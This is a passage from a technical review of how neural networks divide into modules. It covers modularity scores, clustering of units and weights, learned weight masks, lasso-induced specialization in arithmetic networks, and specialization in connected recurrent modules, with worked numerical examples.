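Covariance makes unit 1 more similar to unit 3, which is never on at the same time, than to unit 2, which shares its gate. The measure ignores sign, so it treats perfect opposites as perfectly similar. Input sensitivity identifies the correct pair because a unit's gradient is zero whenever its gate is closed. Output sensitivity can't distinguish the units because the network has only one output. With squared error, loss curvature gives the same values.

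A digit classifier has ten outputs, so downstream measures can separate units that support different digits. But they could group two units that both support the digit 7, even if one responds only to sevens with a crossbar and the other only to those without. Upstream measures have the opposite weakness, because they can group units that respond to the same images but support different answers. The k-means clustering of gates in the object task is also an upstream method.

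### The modularity score

Lange and colleagues then look for the grouping with the highest modularity score, a measure from network science. They set each unit's similarity to itself to zero and divide all the other similarities by their total. The score is

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²)

where e_c is the share of the total similarity that lies within group c. To find a_c, add up all the similarities of each unit in the group, including those to units outside it, and divide by the same sum for the whole layer. If similarities fell at random in proportion to these unit totals, a share of a_c² would lie within the group. The score is therefore high when units are more similar to the rest of their group than their totals alone would predict.

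For example, take six units, A to F. Units A, B and C are all similar to one another, and so are D, E and F. C and D are also similar. Each of these seven similarities is 1 and all others are 0.

| Grouping | Similarity within groups (Σe_c) | Expected share (Σa_c²) | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, DEF | 0.857 | 0.5 | 0.357 |
| AB, CD, EF | 0.429 | 0.347 | 0.082 |
| All six together | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each unit alone | 0 | 0.173 | −0.173 |

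In the best grouping, six of the seven similar pairs lie within a group, so Σe_c is 6/7. Each group accounts for half of the unit totals, so the expected share is ¼ + ¼.

A layer of 64 units can be grouped in far too many ways to test them all. Lange and colleagues therefore split the units repeatedly with a fast approximate method, then try moving randomly chosen units between groups. The search also determines the number of groups, which was rarely more than six.

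### What dropout does to the score

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units. They varied the amount of weight decay, dropout and L1 penalty on the absolute values of the weights. They kept the 249 networks with at least 80 percent accuracy and compared them with 500 untrained ones.

Dropout raised the score more than either weight penalty did, especially for the upstream measures and in the first hidden layer. Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower the score by spreading each function over many units. The number of groups hardly changed, so the increase came from greater similarity within groups. The units in a group had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could pass on the signal when dropout silenced another. Lange and colleagues conclude that this has little to do with modules in the usual sense. Weight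 decay also raised the score, although they had expected no effect, and the L1 penalty had a weaker effect than they had predicted.

The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two types agreed little with each other. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so it probably reflects how the measures work rather than what the networks learned. The upstream measures agreed only after training. Training also slightly increased agreement between the two types.

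*ADAG* (2026), a later method, requires both kinds of similarity when grouping features in attribution graphs, which chart how the parts of a model influence one another. It scores how similar two features are in what drives them and, separately, in what they affect. It then takes the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is zero if either score is zero. Applied to the last two columns of the table of unit pairs, this rule would give 0.99 for units 1 and 2 and zero for the other two pairs.

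### Grouping units and images together

A single similarity score averages over all images, so it can hide a group that matters for only a few of them. Lu and Ester (2019), in *Checking Functional Modularity in DNN by Biclustering Task-Specific Hidden Neurons*, avoid this by grouping units and images at the same time, a technique called biclustering. They build a table with one row per unit and one column per image. Each entry is an attribution score, which estimates how much the unit contributed to the network's answer for that image. The algorithm then looks for sets of rows and columns whose shared entries stand out.

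In the four-unit network, a simple attribution score is a unit's activity multiplied by its output weight:

| Unit | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Units 1 and 2 form a block with the first two inputs, and unit 3 forms another with the last two. Unit 4 contributes to one input from each block, so it fits neither.

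Lu and Ester found that only a few units mattered for any small set of images, and that the images in a group had similar features even though the algorithm did not use labels. Ablation confirmed that the groups were important for telling images apart. However, Lu specifies in a summary of the paper (2019) that the groups are disjoint, so each unit can belong to only one. The method would misrepresent units like unit 4, which serve several sets of images. The results also depend on the attribution score, and Lu lists three methods for calculating it.

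### How much information a group passes on

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, look for groups that carry information from the input to the output. They define a group's relay information as the information shared by the correct label, the network's answer and the group's activity, given the activity of all the other units. To calculate it, they reduce each unit's activity to two levels.

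The search starts with all the hidden units and repeatedly drops the one whose removal reduces relay information the least. With 20 units, it tests 210 sets instead of about a million and takes about 30 seconds instead of 24 hours. Fewer than 0.9 percent of all sets carried more information than the set the search found.

Hintze and Adami first tested the method on a network with known modules. They trained ten small networks, each with two hidden units, to recognize one digit each, then joined them into one network with 20 hidden units. The method correctly identified the pair for each digit. But in an ordinary 20-unit network trained on all ten digits, many units relayed information about each digit, and any modules would have overlapped heavily. Relay information explained at least 75 percent of the variance in the effects of silencing units in the assembled network and at least 45 percent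 in the ordinary one.

The method can miss units that duplicate one another. If two units are exact copies, neither adds information once we know the other's activity, so each seems dispensable. If a set of three units carries the same information as a separate set of two, the search may return either. Hintze and Adami did not expect such duplication to be common, but dropout appears to produce it. They also used tanh units, and Saha and colleagues' results suggest that a tanh network can have modules along directions that don't correspond to any set of units.

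### Clusters in the weights

Researchers can also group units without running the network. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, link units in neighbouring layers by the absolute value of the weight between them and look for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside. They measure the result by the normalized cut, or n-cut. To calculate it, they divide the total strength of the links that leave each group by the total strength of all links attached to its units, then add up the results for all groups. A lower n-cut means clearer clusters. In the six-unit example, one of the seven link ends in each group belongs to a link that leaves it, so each group contributes 1/7 and the n-cut is 2/7, or about 0.29.

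Filan and colleagues divided networks into 12 groups. The n-cut would be about 11 if all units were linked equally. Their untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units scored between 10.2 and 10.4, and most training methods lowered the n-cut. But a few very large weights can create clusters by themselves, so Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and clustered each shuffled network. Networks trained with dropout typically had clearer clusters than their shuffled versions. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports almost no overlap between the n-cuts of networks trained with and without dropout.

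Larger networks gave mixed results. All six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. A version of the VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 usually was not, except when training combined dropout with pruning, which removes small weights.

Clustering by weights needs no data, unlike learned weight masks, which identify the weights that a particular task needs. Because it uses no data, it ignores gates, so it could group units that are never on together, such as units 1 and 3 in the four-unit network. It also ignores biases and the signs of weights, and it counts a large weight fully even if the unit it comes from almost never switches on.

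Aswani and Sethi (2020), in *Activation Functions*, tried to correct for rarely active units by replacing each weight with the correlation between the two units it connects. They compared ReLU and sigmoid networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with and without dropout, and divided each network's units into four groups. The sigmoid networks had lower n-cuts in all eight comparisons. On MNIST without dropout, for example, the weight-based n-cut was 2.37 for the ReLU network (98 percent accuracy) and 2.10 for the sigmoid network (97 percent).

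This suggests that sigmoid units form clearer clusters, but the evidence is weak. Aswani and Sethi trained only one network for each condition and did not compare the networks with shuffled versions, so the difference might come from the sizes of the weights. They also conclude that dropout lowers the n-cut, but the n-cut rose in two of their eight cases. Qian and colleagues found the opposite ranking in networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty.

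### Telling modules from chance

A clustering algorithm returns clusters whether or not the data contain any. Suppose six units form a ring in which each is similar only to its two neighbours. All six have the same role, but dividing them into two sets of three neighbours gives

Q = 4/6 − 1/2 = 0.17

Grouping into three pairs of neighbours gives the same score. Five groupings tie for the best score, so any boundaries the algorithm finds are arbitrary. The score also ignores the overall strength of the similarities because it divides them by their total, so multiplying every similarity by 0.01 would not change the result.

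*The Confusion is Real* (2026) cites a common rule that values above 0.3 indicate meaningful groups. The rule separates the ring from the six-unit example, but the score that chance produces depends on the number of units and how the similarities vary. A better approach is to repeat the analysis on comparison cases without the structure in question:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
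|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | Architecture and images | Training produced the groups |
| Weights shuffled within each layer | The set of weight values | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Each unit's responses shuffled across images | The unit's own range of activity | The units' responses are related |
| Links rewired at random | The number of links to each unit | The links are concentrated within groups |
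| Random groups of units | Group size and layer | The units have more in common than others in the layer |

*Transformer Connectomics* (2026), which groups the attention heads of language models, rewires the links by repeatedly swapping the ends of two links, so that every head keeps the same number of links. It then reruns the clustering algorithm, because searching for the best grouping raises the score even on random links.

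In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clusters of units have a distinct function. They clustered the units of several image classifiers by weights or by correlated activity, then compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. If the clusters were no different from random groups, about one in 20 would rank above all 19.

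Silencing the clusters showed that unusually many were important for accuracy. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, silencing a cluster reduced accuracy less on average than silencing a random group of units, so the positive result there came from a minority of clusters.

Hod and colleagues also generated images to activate a whole group at once. Clusters usually responded more strongly to their images than random groups did to theirs, which suggests that the units in a cluster detect related features. But clusters were rarely specific to a class of images. In VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, silencing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than silencing a random group did. This fits Srivastava and colleagues' finding that the whole pattern of active units identifies the digit, because a pattern can combine groups that many classes share.

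Clusters based on weights and clusters based on activity did about equally well in these tests. Both methods find some groups with a function, but they may not find the same groups.

### Gates in large classifiers

The gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels shows which pixels would raise the score. In a ReLU network, this gradient is the row for that class in the linear map that the network applies to the image. In large classifiers, these gradients usually look like noise. Satkiewicz (2025) argues in *Tapping Into the Black Box* that the noise comes from gates that are barely on or barely off.

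He leaves the forward calculation unchanged but softens each gate when calculating the gradient. A unit with sum z gets the gate 1/(1 + e^(−z/0.3)) instead of 0 or 1. Sums of 0.03 and −0.03 give nearly equal gates, 0.52 and 0.48, while a sum of 1.5 still gives 0.99. He calls the resulting gradient an excitation pullback.

Satkiewicz tested this on three networks pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121. The pullbacks showed recognizable features of the chosen class, and changing an image in the direction of a pullback added such features. The results looked similar across the three networks and did not depend much on how soft the gates were. They were harder to reproduce with newer ResNet50 weights.

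He proposes that a network settles early in training on a stable set of routes through strongly active units, and then learns almost like a linear model with fixed gates. The images are consistent with this but can't test it, since all three networks had finished training. Srivastava and colleagues provide some evidence from MNIST, where an average unit's gate at first flipped for up to 20 percent of the images between one pass through the data and the next, but soon for less than 5 percent. In a layer of 1,000 units, 5 percent would still mean 50 flipped gates per image. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026), which studies training with step sizes near or beyond the limit of stability, reports that gates in a digit classifier with 16 hidden units kept switching until late in training.

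A pullback gives every route a weight for each image. Even if the routes are stable, dividing the units into modules would still require finding which routes are strong for the same images.

### Training each class to use its own units

Ordinary training does not give each class its own units, so extracting a module for a single class from a finished network is difficult. Two extraction methods applied to VGG16 on CIFAR-10 produced modules that each contained more than half of the network's weights. Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, use these methods as a comparison for their own, MODA, which shapes the activity during training. It adds three terms to the loss in every layer:

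- Affinity rewards similar activity for images of the same class.
- Dispersion rewards dissimilar activity for images of different classes.
- Compactness penalizes the total activity, which pushes weak responses to zero.

Affinity and dispersion both use the cosine between two lists of unit activities. Because ReLU outputs are never negative, the cosine is zero only when no unit is active in both lists, so dispersion pushes different classes to use different units. After training, the module for a class consists of the units that are on for at least 90 percent of its training images, together with their weights.

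Ngo and colleagues tested three networks on five sets of images. Average accuracy was 83.7 percent with their training method, compared with 83.9 percent after ordinary training. The largest loss was for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 93.4 to 90.9 percent. Their method took a third longer to train on average. They also combined VGG16 modules, without retraining, to classify subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes. Average accuracy was 94.5 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the ordinary network.

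In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, a module contained 2.7 percent of the network's weights on average, and two modules shared 1.4 percent. Almost all of the sharing was in the early layers. Modules shared more than 99 percent of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15 percent in the last three.

The separation largely disappeared on two sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The VGG16 modules were still small, with 8 to 9 percent of the weights, but any two of them shared about 90 percent of those weights. In ResNet18, each module contained at least 98 percent of the network. The drop in accuracy was also small, but hardly any units belonged to only one class.

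## Several arithmetic rules in one network: finding subnetworks of weights

Most of the modules described so far are groups of units. But two functions can share a unit and still use different weights. Suppose a hidden unit is connected to two inputs and two outputs, each by a weight of 1. In task A, the first input is positive, the second is zero, and only the first output counts. In task B, the first input is zero, the second is positive, and only the second output counts. The unit is on in both tasks, so silencing it ruins both. Yet task A needs only the weights from the first input and to the first output, and task B needs only the other two.

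In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) look for modules among the weights rather than the units, which they compare to wires that merely transmit information.

### Learning a mask for each function

They first train a network on a whole task and freeze its weights. Then they learn a mask for each function, which is a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove:

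1. Give each weight wᵢ a number lᵢ that sets the probability of keeping it, σ(lᵢ) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). Every probability starts at 0.9.
2. Draw a random mask from these probabilities, multiply the weights by it and run the network on examples of one function, such as addition.
3. Adjust the numbers lᵢ to reduce the loss plus α Σ lᵢ. The second term pushes every probability down, so only weights that reduce the loss keep a high one.
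4. After many repetitions, keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

A choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so step 3 needs a substitute. For each weight, the method draws two random numbers U₁ and U₂ between 0 and 1 and calculates

sᵢ = σ(lᵢ − log(log U₁ / log U₂))

The mask entry is 1 if sᵢ is above 0.5, which happens with probability σ(lᵢ). The gradient calculation treats the entry as if it were sᵢ. The final mask contains only zeros and ones because fractions could change what the network computes by rescaling its weights.

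Csordás and colleagues use the masks to test for two properties. A network shows specialization if it uses different weights for different functions. It shows reuse if it uses the same weights when it performs the same function in two places.

Counting shared weights can mislead when one function needs many more weights than the other. In one network, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the shared weights would have made up only 26 percent of those that either function used. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on accuracy. They test each function with the mask and with the inverted mask, which removes exactly the weights the mask keeps.

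### Adding, multiplying and adding twice

The specialization test used a network with five layers of 2,000 ReLU units. It received a pair of two-digit numbers and a cue to add or multiply them, and had to output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs.

For the reuse test, a similar network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. It received one pair at a time, because it could not use the same weights for both pairs at once.

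Both networks were perfectly accurate before any weights were removed, and each mask preserved perfect accuracy on its own function. The table shows the results for the inverted masks.

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on first function | Accuracy on second function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply | Those for addition | 13% (addition) | 69% (multiplication) |
| Add or multiply | Those for multiplication | 20% (addition) | 17% (multiplication) |
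| Add twice | Those for a + b | 20% (a + b) | 94% (c + d) |
| Add twice | Those for c + d | 92% (a + b) | 21% (c + d) |

The first network scores about 0.03 on Saha and colleagues' double-dissociation measure and the second about 0.71, so two copies of one operation were much easier to separate than two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that how many weights two operations share depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. In the first network, the operations shared the most weights in the input and output layers.

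They do see some specialization in the first network, because its hidden layers shared fewer weights and addition's mask alone gave 0 percent accuracy on multiplication. But with that mask, the network tended to add even when cued to multiply. The mask had been trained only on additions, so training did not favor keeping the weights that respond to the cue. The 0 percent accuracy may therefore partly reflect the loss of those weights, and not just missing multiplication weights.

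The evidence that the network fails to reuse weights is stronger. Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, so that the hidden layers received no information about which pair was in use. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers, so the method can detect sharing when it exists.

A network trained on a series of scrambled versions of MNIST also shared few weights between versions. Each version rearranged the pixels differently, so a new first layer would have been enough to undo the change, but the network shared fewer than 20 percent of its weights until it began to run out of free ones. When the masks were initialized to favor weights already in use, sharing in the later layers rose considerably, so the network could have reused those weights.

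Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing is the obstacle to reusing one adder. The network would have to convert both pairs of numbers to the same internal form and then send each sum to a different output. The same weights would have to both route and transform the numbers. Networks did learn to share hidden weights in Saxe and colleagues' routing task, but there each shared set could serve up to 100 routes. An adder shared by two pairs would serve only two, so its advantage over separate adders would be much smaller.

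### Weights that one image class needs

Csordás and colleagues also applied masks to convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one mask on all ten classes, then ten more, each with one class left out. They left the missing class's output connections in place, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the earlier layers.

Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 percent in a small network and by almost 100 percent in ResNet-110, while accuracy on the other classes fell little. Without the weights for airplanes, the small network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Dropout made the small network depend more on class-specific weights.

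This can be consistent with Hod and colleagues' finding that clusters of units are rarely specific to a class, because many classes can share a unit without sharing all of its weights. The masks may also exaggerate how separate the classes' weights are. When the data contains no airplanes, any weight that raises the airplane score can only cause errors, so training favors removing it. Some of the lost accuracy may come from removing these weights, rather than from removing weights needed only for airplanes.

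### Five rules and a penalty on weights

Csordás and colleagues trained their arithmetic networks without penalizing large weights. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested whether such a penalty produces modules.

The network has three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. It takes two seven-digit binary numbers, a and b, and learns five rules together: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). Each rule has its own block of seven outputs for the last seven binary digits of the result, so the network computes all five results at once and needs no cue to indicate which rule to apply.

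The loss is the average squared error over the rules plus a penalty. The penalty is the mean of |w|^γ within each weight matrix, summed over the matrices and multiplied by a coefficient. With γ = 1, this is the lasso penalty, which can push weights to exactly zero. Shi and colleagues report the penalty's strength as l, which is five times the coefficient in these experiments, so l = 5 means a coefficient of 1.

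After training, they extract a subnetwork for each rule:

1. Set one weight to zero and measure the average squared change in the rule's seven outputs. This is the weight's score for the rule. Restore the weight and repeat for all 194,700 weights.
2. In each weight matrix, select the quarter of weights with the highest scores, leaving out any whose score is practically zero.
3. Set all the other weights to zero at once, leave the biases unchanged and test the remaining subnetwork on every rule.

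Without a penalty, the subnetworks contained about a quarter of the weights, as the procedure requires, but lost some accuracy on their own rules. With l = 1, they were about as large and much more accurate. With l = 5, many weights had scores near zero, so the subnetworks were far smaller, but they were almost as accurate as the full network.

The subnetworks did worse on the other rules, but the gap would be larger if an answer counted only when every digit was right. Shi and colleagues measure relative accuracy, which is the number of binary digits a subnetwork gets right divided by the number the full network gets right. Guessing gets half the digits right, and some digits never change, such as the second-lowest digit of a square, which is always 0. If the full network gets 80 percent of the digits right, a subnetwork that guesses still has a relative accuracy of about 0.63.

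The pattern also appeared with logical rules, with images of digits in place of binary numbers and in a small transformer.

### Measuring how specialized the weights are

To measure specialization, Shi and colleagues calculate how each weight's importance is divided among the rules. For a given weight, let Vᵣ be its score for rule r, divided by the average squared size of that rule's outputs. If the weight isn't in the rule's subnetwork, Vᵣ is zero. Let A be the sum of the five values and pᵣ = Vᵣ/A the share that belongs to rule r. The weight's concentration is

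z = (Σ pᵣ² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

This is 1 if the weight matters for one rule only, 0.375 if it matters equally for two and 0 if it matters equally for all five. The modularity M of a weight matrix is the average of z, weighted by importance:

M = Σ A z / Σ A

where the sums run over the selected weights. For example, suppose a matrix has one weight with importance 3 that serves a single rule and one with importance 1 that serves two rules equally. Then M = (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.375)/4, or about 0.84.

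For the weights leading into the third and deepest hidden layer, the median M over 30 networks was 0.277 without a penalty, 0.481 with l = 1 and 0.883 with l = 5. These values come from a faster approximation that estimates each score from a gradient. With l = 5, the median rose from 0.516 after 1,000 epochs to 0.883 after 5,000. Raising l to 10 did not increase it further. The second layer reached intermediate values, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialized: many of its weights were used for several rules.

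At the same strength, a penalty on squared weights gave larger subnetworks, lower accuracy and less specialization in the deeper layers than the lasso. A squared penalty weakens as a weight approaches zero, so it leaves many small weights in place, while the lasso pushes with constant force and can eliminate them.

The separate output blocks may explain why specialization is strongest in the deepest layer. A weight leading into that layer can affect only the rules its unit connects to. If the penalty leaves a unit with output weights to only one block, every weight leading into that unit becomes specific to one rule. A first-layer weight influences the outputs through many later units, so its effects are harder to confine to one rule.

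### Two meanings of reuse

Shi and colleagues also found that subnetworks could work in new combinations without retraining. They calculated the fifth rule, a(a + b), in two ways. In the first, the addition subnetwork calculated a + b, and the researchers rounded its outputs to zeros and ones and passed them to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. In the second, two subnetworks calculated a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added the results. With l = 5 and l = 10, both versions did at least as well on the fifth rule as the full network.

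This result doesn't contradict Csordás and colleagues, who asked whether a network itself uses the same weights in two places. Shi and colleagues did the routing themselves, running separate masked copies one after another and converting each result into the format of the original inputs. The full network could work the same way if someone fed its addition output back into its inputs, so success doesn't require separate modules. Recombination also worked without the penalty, although the subnetworks were much larger.

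Combining subnetworks inside a single network is harder. In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) extracted 39 subnetworks from a speech model, each of which detected one vowel or consonant. Merging two subnetworks by keeping every weight and connection that either used made both less accurate, partly because parts used by one could interfere with the other. A more careful procedure merged parts only if accuracy barely fell. The merged system transcribed 64.8 percent of syllables correctly, compared with 66.0 percent for the separate subnetworks.

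Neither arithmetic study tested whether a network's answer to a(a + b) depends on the weights it uses for a + b. Removing the addition subnetwork and then testing the network on a(a + b) would show whether it does.

### Penalty, task or method

The two studies differ in more than the penalty:

| | Csordás and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on weights | None | Lasso, at several strengths |
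| Functions per input | One at a time | All five at once |
| Outputs | Common to addition and multiplication, separate for the two additions | Separate for each rule |
| Choice of weights | All weights together, by training a mask | Each weight by its own score |
| Test of a subnetwork | Keep it, then remove it | Keep it |

The penalty affects specialization as Shi and colleagues measure it, since they varied its strength while keeping the task and the method the same. But part of the increase may come from the method. It scores weights one at a time, so it can overlook duplicate weights, just as Hintze and Adami's search can overlook duplicate units. A penalty discourages duplicates, and once they are gone, the scores identify the important weights more reliably, even if the functions are no more separate than before.

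Learned masks don't have this weakness, and they find more compact subnetworks in sparse models than in dense ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, up to about 999 in 1,000. They learned masks over individual units and similar small parts for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. The subnetworks had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar overall loss. This is evidence that sparsity makes subnetworks more compact, but small subnetworks can still overlap.

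Which layers specialize probably depends on the task. In Csordás and colleagues' network, addition and multiplication used the same outputs, and the output layer was among the most shared. Shi and colleagues gave each rule its own outputs, and the deepest hidden layer was the most specialized.

The studies differ on reuse because they tested different things, so the difference isn't evidence about the penalty. A lasso penalty might encourage the reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find, because two adders need more weights than one. Training their double-addition network with a penalty would test this, as long as routing both additions through one adder doesn't take more weights than a second adder would.

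### Sufficient but not necessary

If a subnetwork still works after everything else is removed, its weights are sufficient for the function, but the full network may not need them. Suppose two groups of weights each add 0.8 to an output that counts as 1 when it exceeds 0.5. Either group is sufficient on its own, so the output still counts as 1 if the other is removed.

Csordás and colleagues found such redundancy in the double-addition network. When they removed the hidden weights selected for one pair but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy on that pair was still around 90 percent. The hidden layers evidently contained other weights that could do the same addition. The low accuracy in the earlier table therefore depended on also removing weights from the input and output layers.

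Redundancy also occurs in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks of one model that both had perfect accuracy at identifying a sentence's indirect object. They shared only 4.1 percent of the parts that either used. Finding one of them would not show that it is the only mechanism for the task, or the one the model usually relies on.

To show that a subnetwork is necessary, researchers have to remove it and leave the rest of the network intact. Gao and colleagues did this and found that performance fell sharply. Shi and colleagues removed weights only one at a time, to calculate the scores. They acknowledge that this can miss redundant routes and effects that depend on several weights together.

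A weight can also be necessary for a rule without being specific to it. For example, a first-layer weight that carries part of the number a may be necessary for four of the five rules.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested both properties on networks that had to detect whether one shape was inside another and whether the two touched. In many cases, a subnetwork could detect one relation but not the other, and removing it impaired detection of that relation more. Lepori and colleagues suggest that Csordás and colleagues found little reuse on more complex tasks because their method looked for weights that handle particular sets of examples, not weights that carry out a step common to many examples, such as repeating a command.

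### When a mask creates a function

A mask can also produce a function that the network never learned. Suppose a network has learned only to calculate a − b, using a weight of 1 for a and −1 for b. A mask trained to copy a would remove the second weight, and the masked network would output exactly a. The network would then seem to contain a copying module, even though it had only learned to subtract.

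With enough weights to choose from, masks can do this even in untrained networks, where the functions did not exist until the masks selected them. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports 80 percent accuracy on MNIST and 24 percent on CIFAR-10 from random weights, using simple masks based on how the weights would have changed in training. Learned masks do better, and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that they can match a trained dense network. In *Supermasks in Superposition*, Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) kept one random network fixed and learned a separate mask for each of 2,500 scrambled versions of MNIST.

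One precaution is to train the same kind of mask on a random network. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that masks performed substantially better on trained networks. When Lepori and colleagues made this comparison, all but three of their results for image models differed significantly from those for random networks.

As another check, Csordás and colleagues applied a mask to about half of a network's layers and left the others whole. If the mask had created a new function, the masked layers would probably have produced signals that the unmasked ones could not use. But accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was the large double-addition network with its early layers masked, perhaps because the mask cut some of its redundant routes in half.

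Shi and colleagues' method has less freedom to create a function, because it ranks weights by their effect in the intact network and never trains the mask for accuracy. However, removing at least three quarters of the weights changes the sums of the remaining units and can flip their gates. A subnetwork can then produce the right answer through activation patterns that never occur in the full network.

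## Networks built from separate parts

With Shi and colleagues' penalty, training determined which connections weakened. Experimenters can instead divide a network into parts before training, then test whether each part develops its own function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), Béna and Goodman gave two modules a task they could easily split, but the modules split it clearly only when very few connections joined them.

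### Two modules that need to exchange one bit

Each of the two modules is a recurrent network of n hidden units, all connected to one another. Each module connects to the other through a fraction p of the n² possible connections. In the main experiment, n is 25 and each module receives its own image of a handwritten digit.

The network must report one of the digits if both are even or both are odd, and the other digit if one is even and one is odd. Each module can recognize its own digit alone. It needs only one bit of information from the other module, which is whether that module's digit is even or odd.

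Béna and Goodman describe the wiring with the modularity score Q, the same score that Lange and colleagues used to group units in image classifiers. Connections within modules make up 1/(1 + p) of the total, and chance would put half of all connections there, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With two modules, Q cannot exceed 0.5.

| Connections in each direction | p | Q |
|---|---|---|
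| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 208 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

### Measuring specialization

To describe function, they start from M(m, k), the strength of the link between module m and digit k. They rescale it using b, its value when there is no link, then compare the two digits and the two modules:

M̄(m, k) = (M(m, k) − b) / (1 − b)

F_m = M̄(m, 1) − M̄(m, 2) and F = |F₁ − F₂| / 2

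F is 1 if each module is linked to a different digit and to nothing else. They estimate M in three ways:

- Probing: they freeze the trained network and train a new classifier to identify digit k from the activity of module m alone.
- Ablation: they train a new classifier on both modules together, mask one module and measure how much worse the classifier identifies digit k.
- Correlation: they test whether module m's activity is more similar than usual for pairs of inputs that share digit k.

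For example, suppose a probe of module 1 identifies that module's own digit with 91 percent accuracy and the other digit with 55 percent. Guessing gives 10 percent, so the rescaled values are 0.9 and 0.5, and F₁ is 0.4. If a probe of module 2 is equally accurate on that module's own digit and on the other digit, F is also 0.4. But if module 1 encodes both digits perfectly and module 2 encodes neither, F is 0, although the modules differ.

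Probing and ablation both use newly trained classifiers, so they locate information about the digits. None of the three measures involves silencing a module and then testing the network on its original task, so they cannot show which module the network's answers depend on.

### When the wiring produced specialization

All three measures stayed low even when Q was above 0.4, a level usually considered very modular, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum. In the 2021 version of the paper, two of the three rose only when Q was above about 0.49.

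The change looks sharp partly because of the scale. Cutting the connections between the modules from 69 to 6 removes more than 90 percent of them but raises Q by only 0.09. Plotting specialization against the logarithm of p shows more clearly that it falls as the number of connections grows. Accuracy rises as connections are added, so the most specialized networks were also the least accurate.

A few connections can carry a lot of information, since each one transmits a number rather than a bit at every time step. The receiving module can also spread this information among its own units. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that modular wiring leads to modular function only if paths of several steps also stay within modules. A single connection between two dense modules breaks this condition, because within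 three steps it lets each of the 25 units in the sending module influence each of the 25 in the other. Béna and Goodman ran their networks for two to five steps.

Further experiments varied the modules' resources and inputs. When each module saw only its own digit, specialization depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules. When both modules saw both digits, specialization was weaker and depended mainly on module size. The modules began to divide the work only when each had too few units to recognize both digits on its own.

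Making the two digits match more often also reduced specialization, because one digit then helps to predict the other. Drawing the two inputs from different sets of letters increased specialization, as did placing a narrow layer of five units between the modules and the output.

A common output layer also led to more specialization than separate outputs did. With separate outputs, the module with the largest output value gives the answer, and one module often took over this role. This lowers F because that module needs information about both digits. Béna and Goodman note that deciding and supplying context could count as two specialized functions, which their measures do not detect.

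Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With a constant image, it dropped as soon as densely connected modules began to communicate and then stayed level, but with noise that changed at every step, it kept falling. When one digit appeared first, the module that had not yet received its own digit began to encode the other one. A module can therefore change what it encodes within a single trial, while its wiring stays the same.

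*Dynamics of specialization* finds that building a network from modules does not guarantee that they specialize. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a theoretical study of linear modules, reaches the same conclusion.

### Would ReLU modules behave differently?

The 2021 version specifies tanh units, while the final version describes the modules only as "vanilla" recurrent networks. The main result probably carries over to ReLU, because it concerns how much information crosses between the modules. The measures also use the activity of a whole module, so the mixed selectivity of single tanh units, which Saha and colleagues discuss, doesn't distort them.

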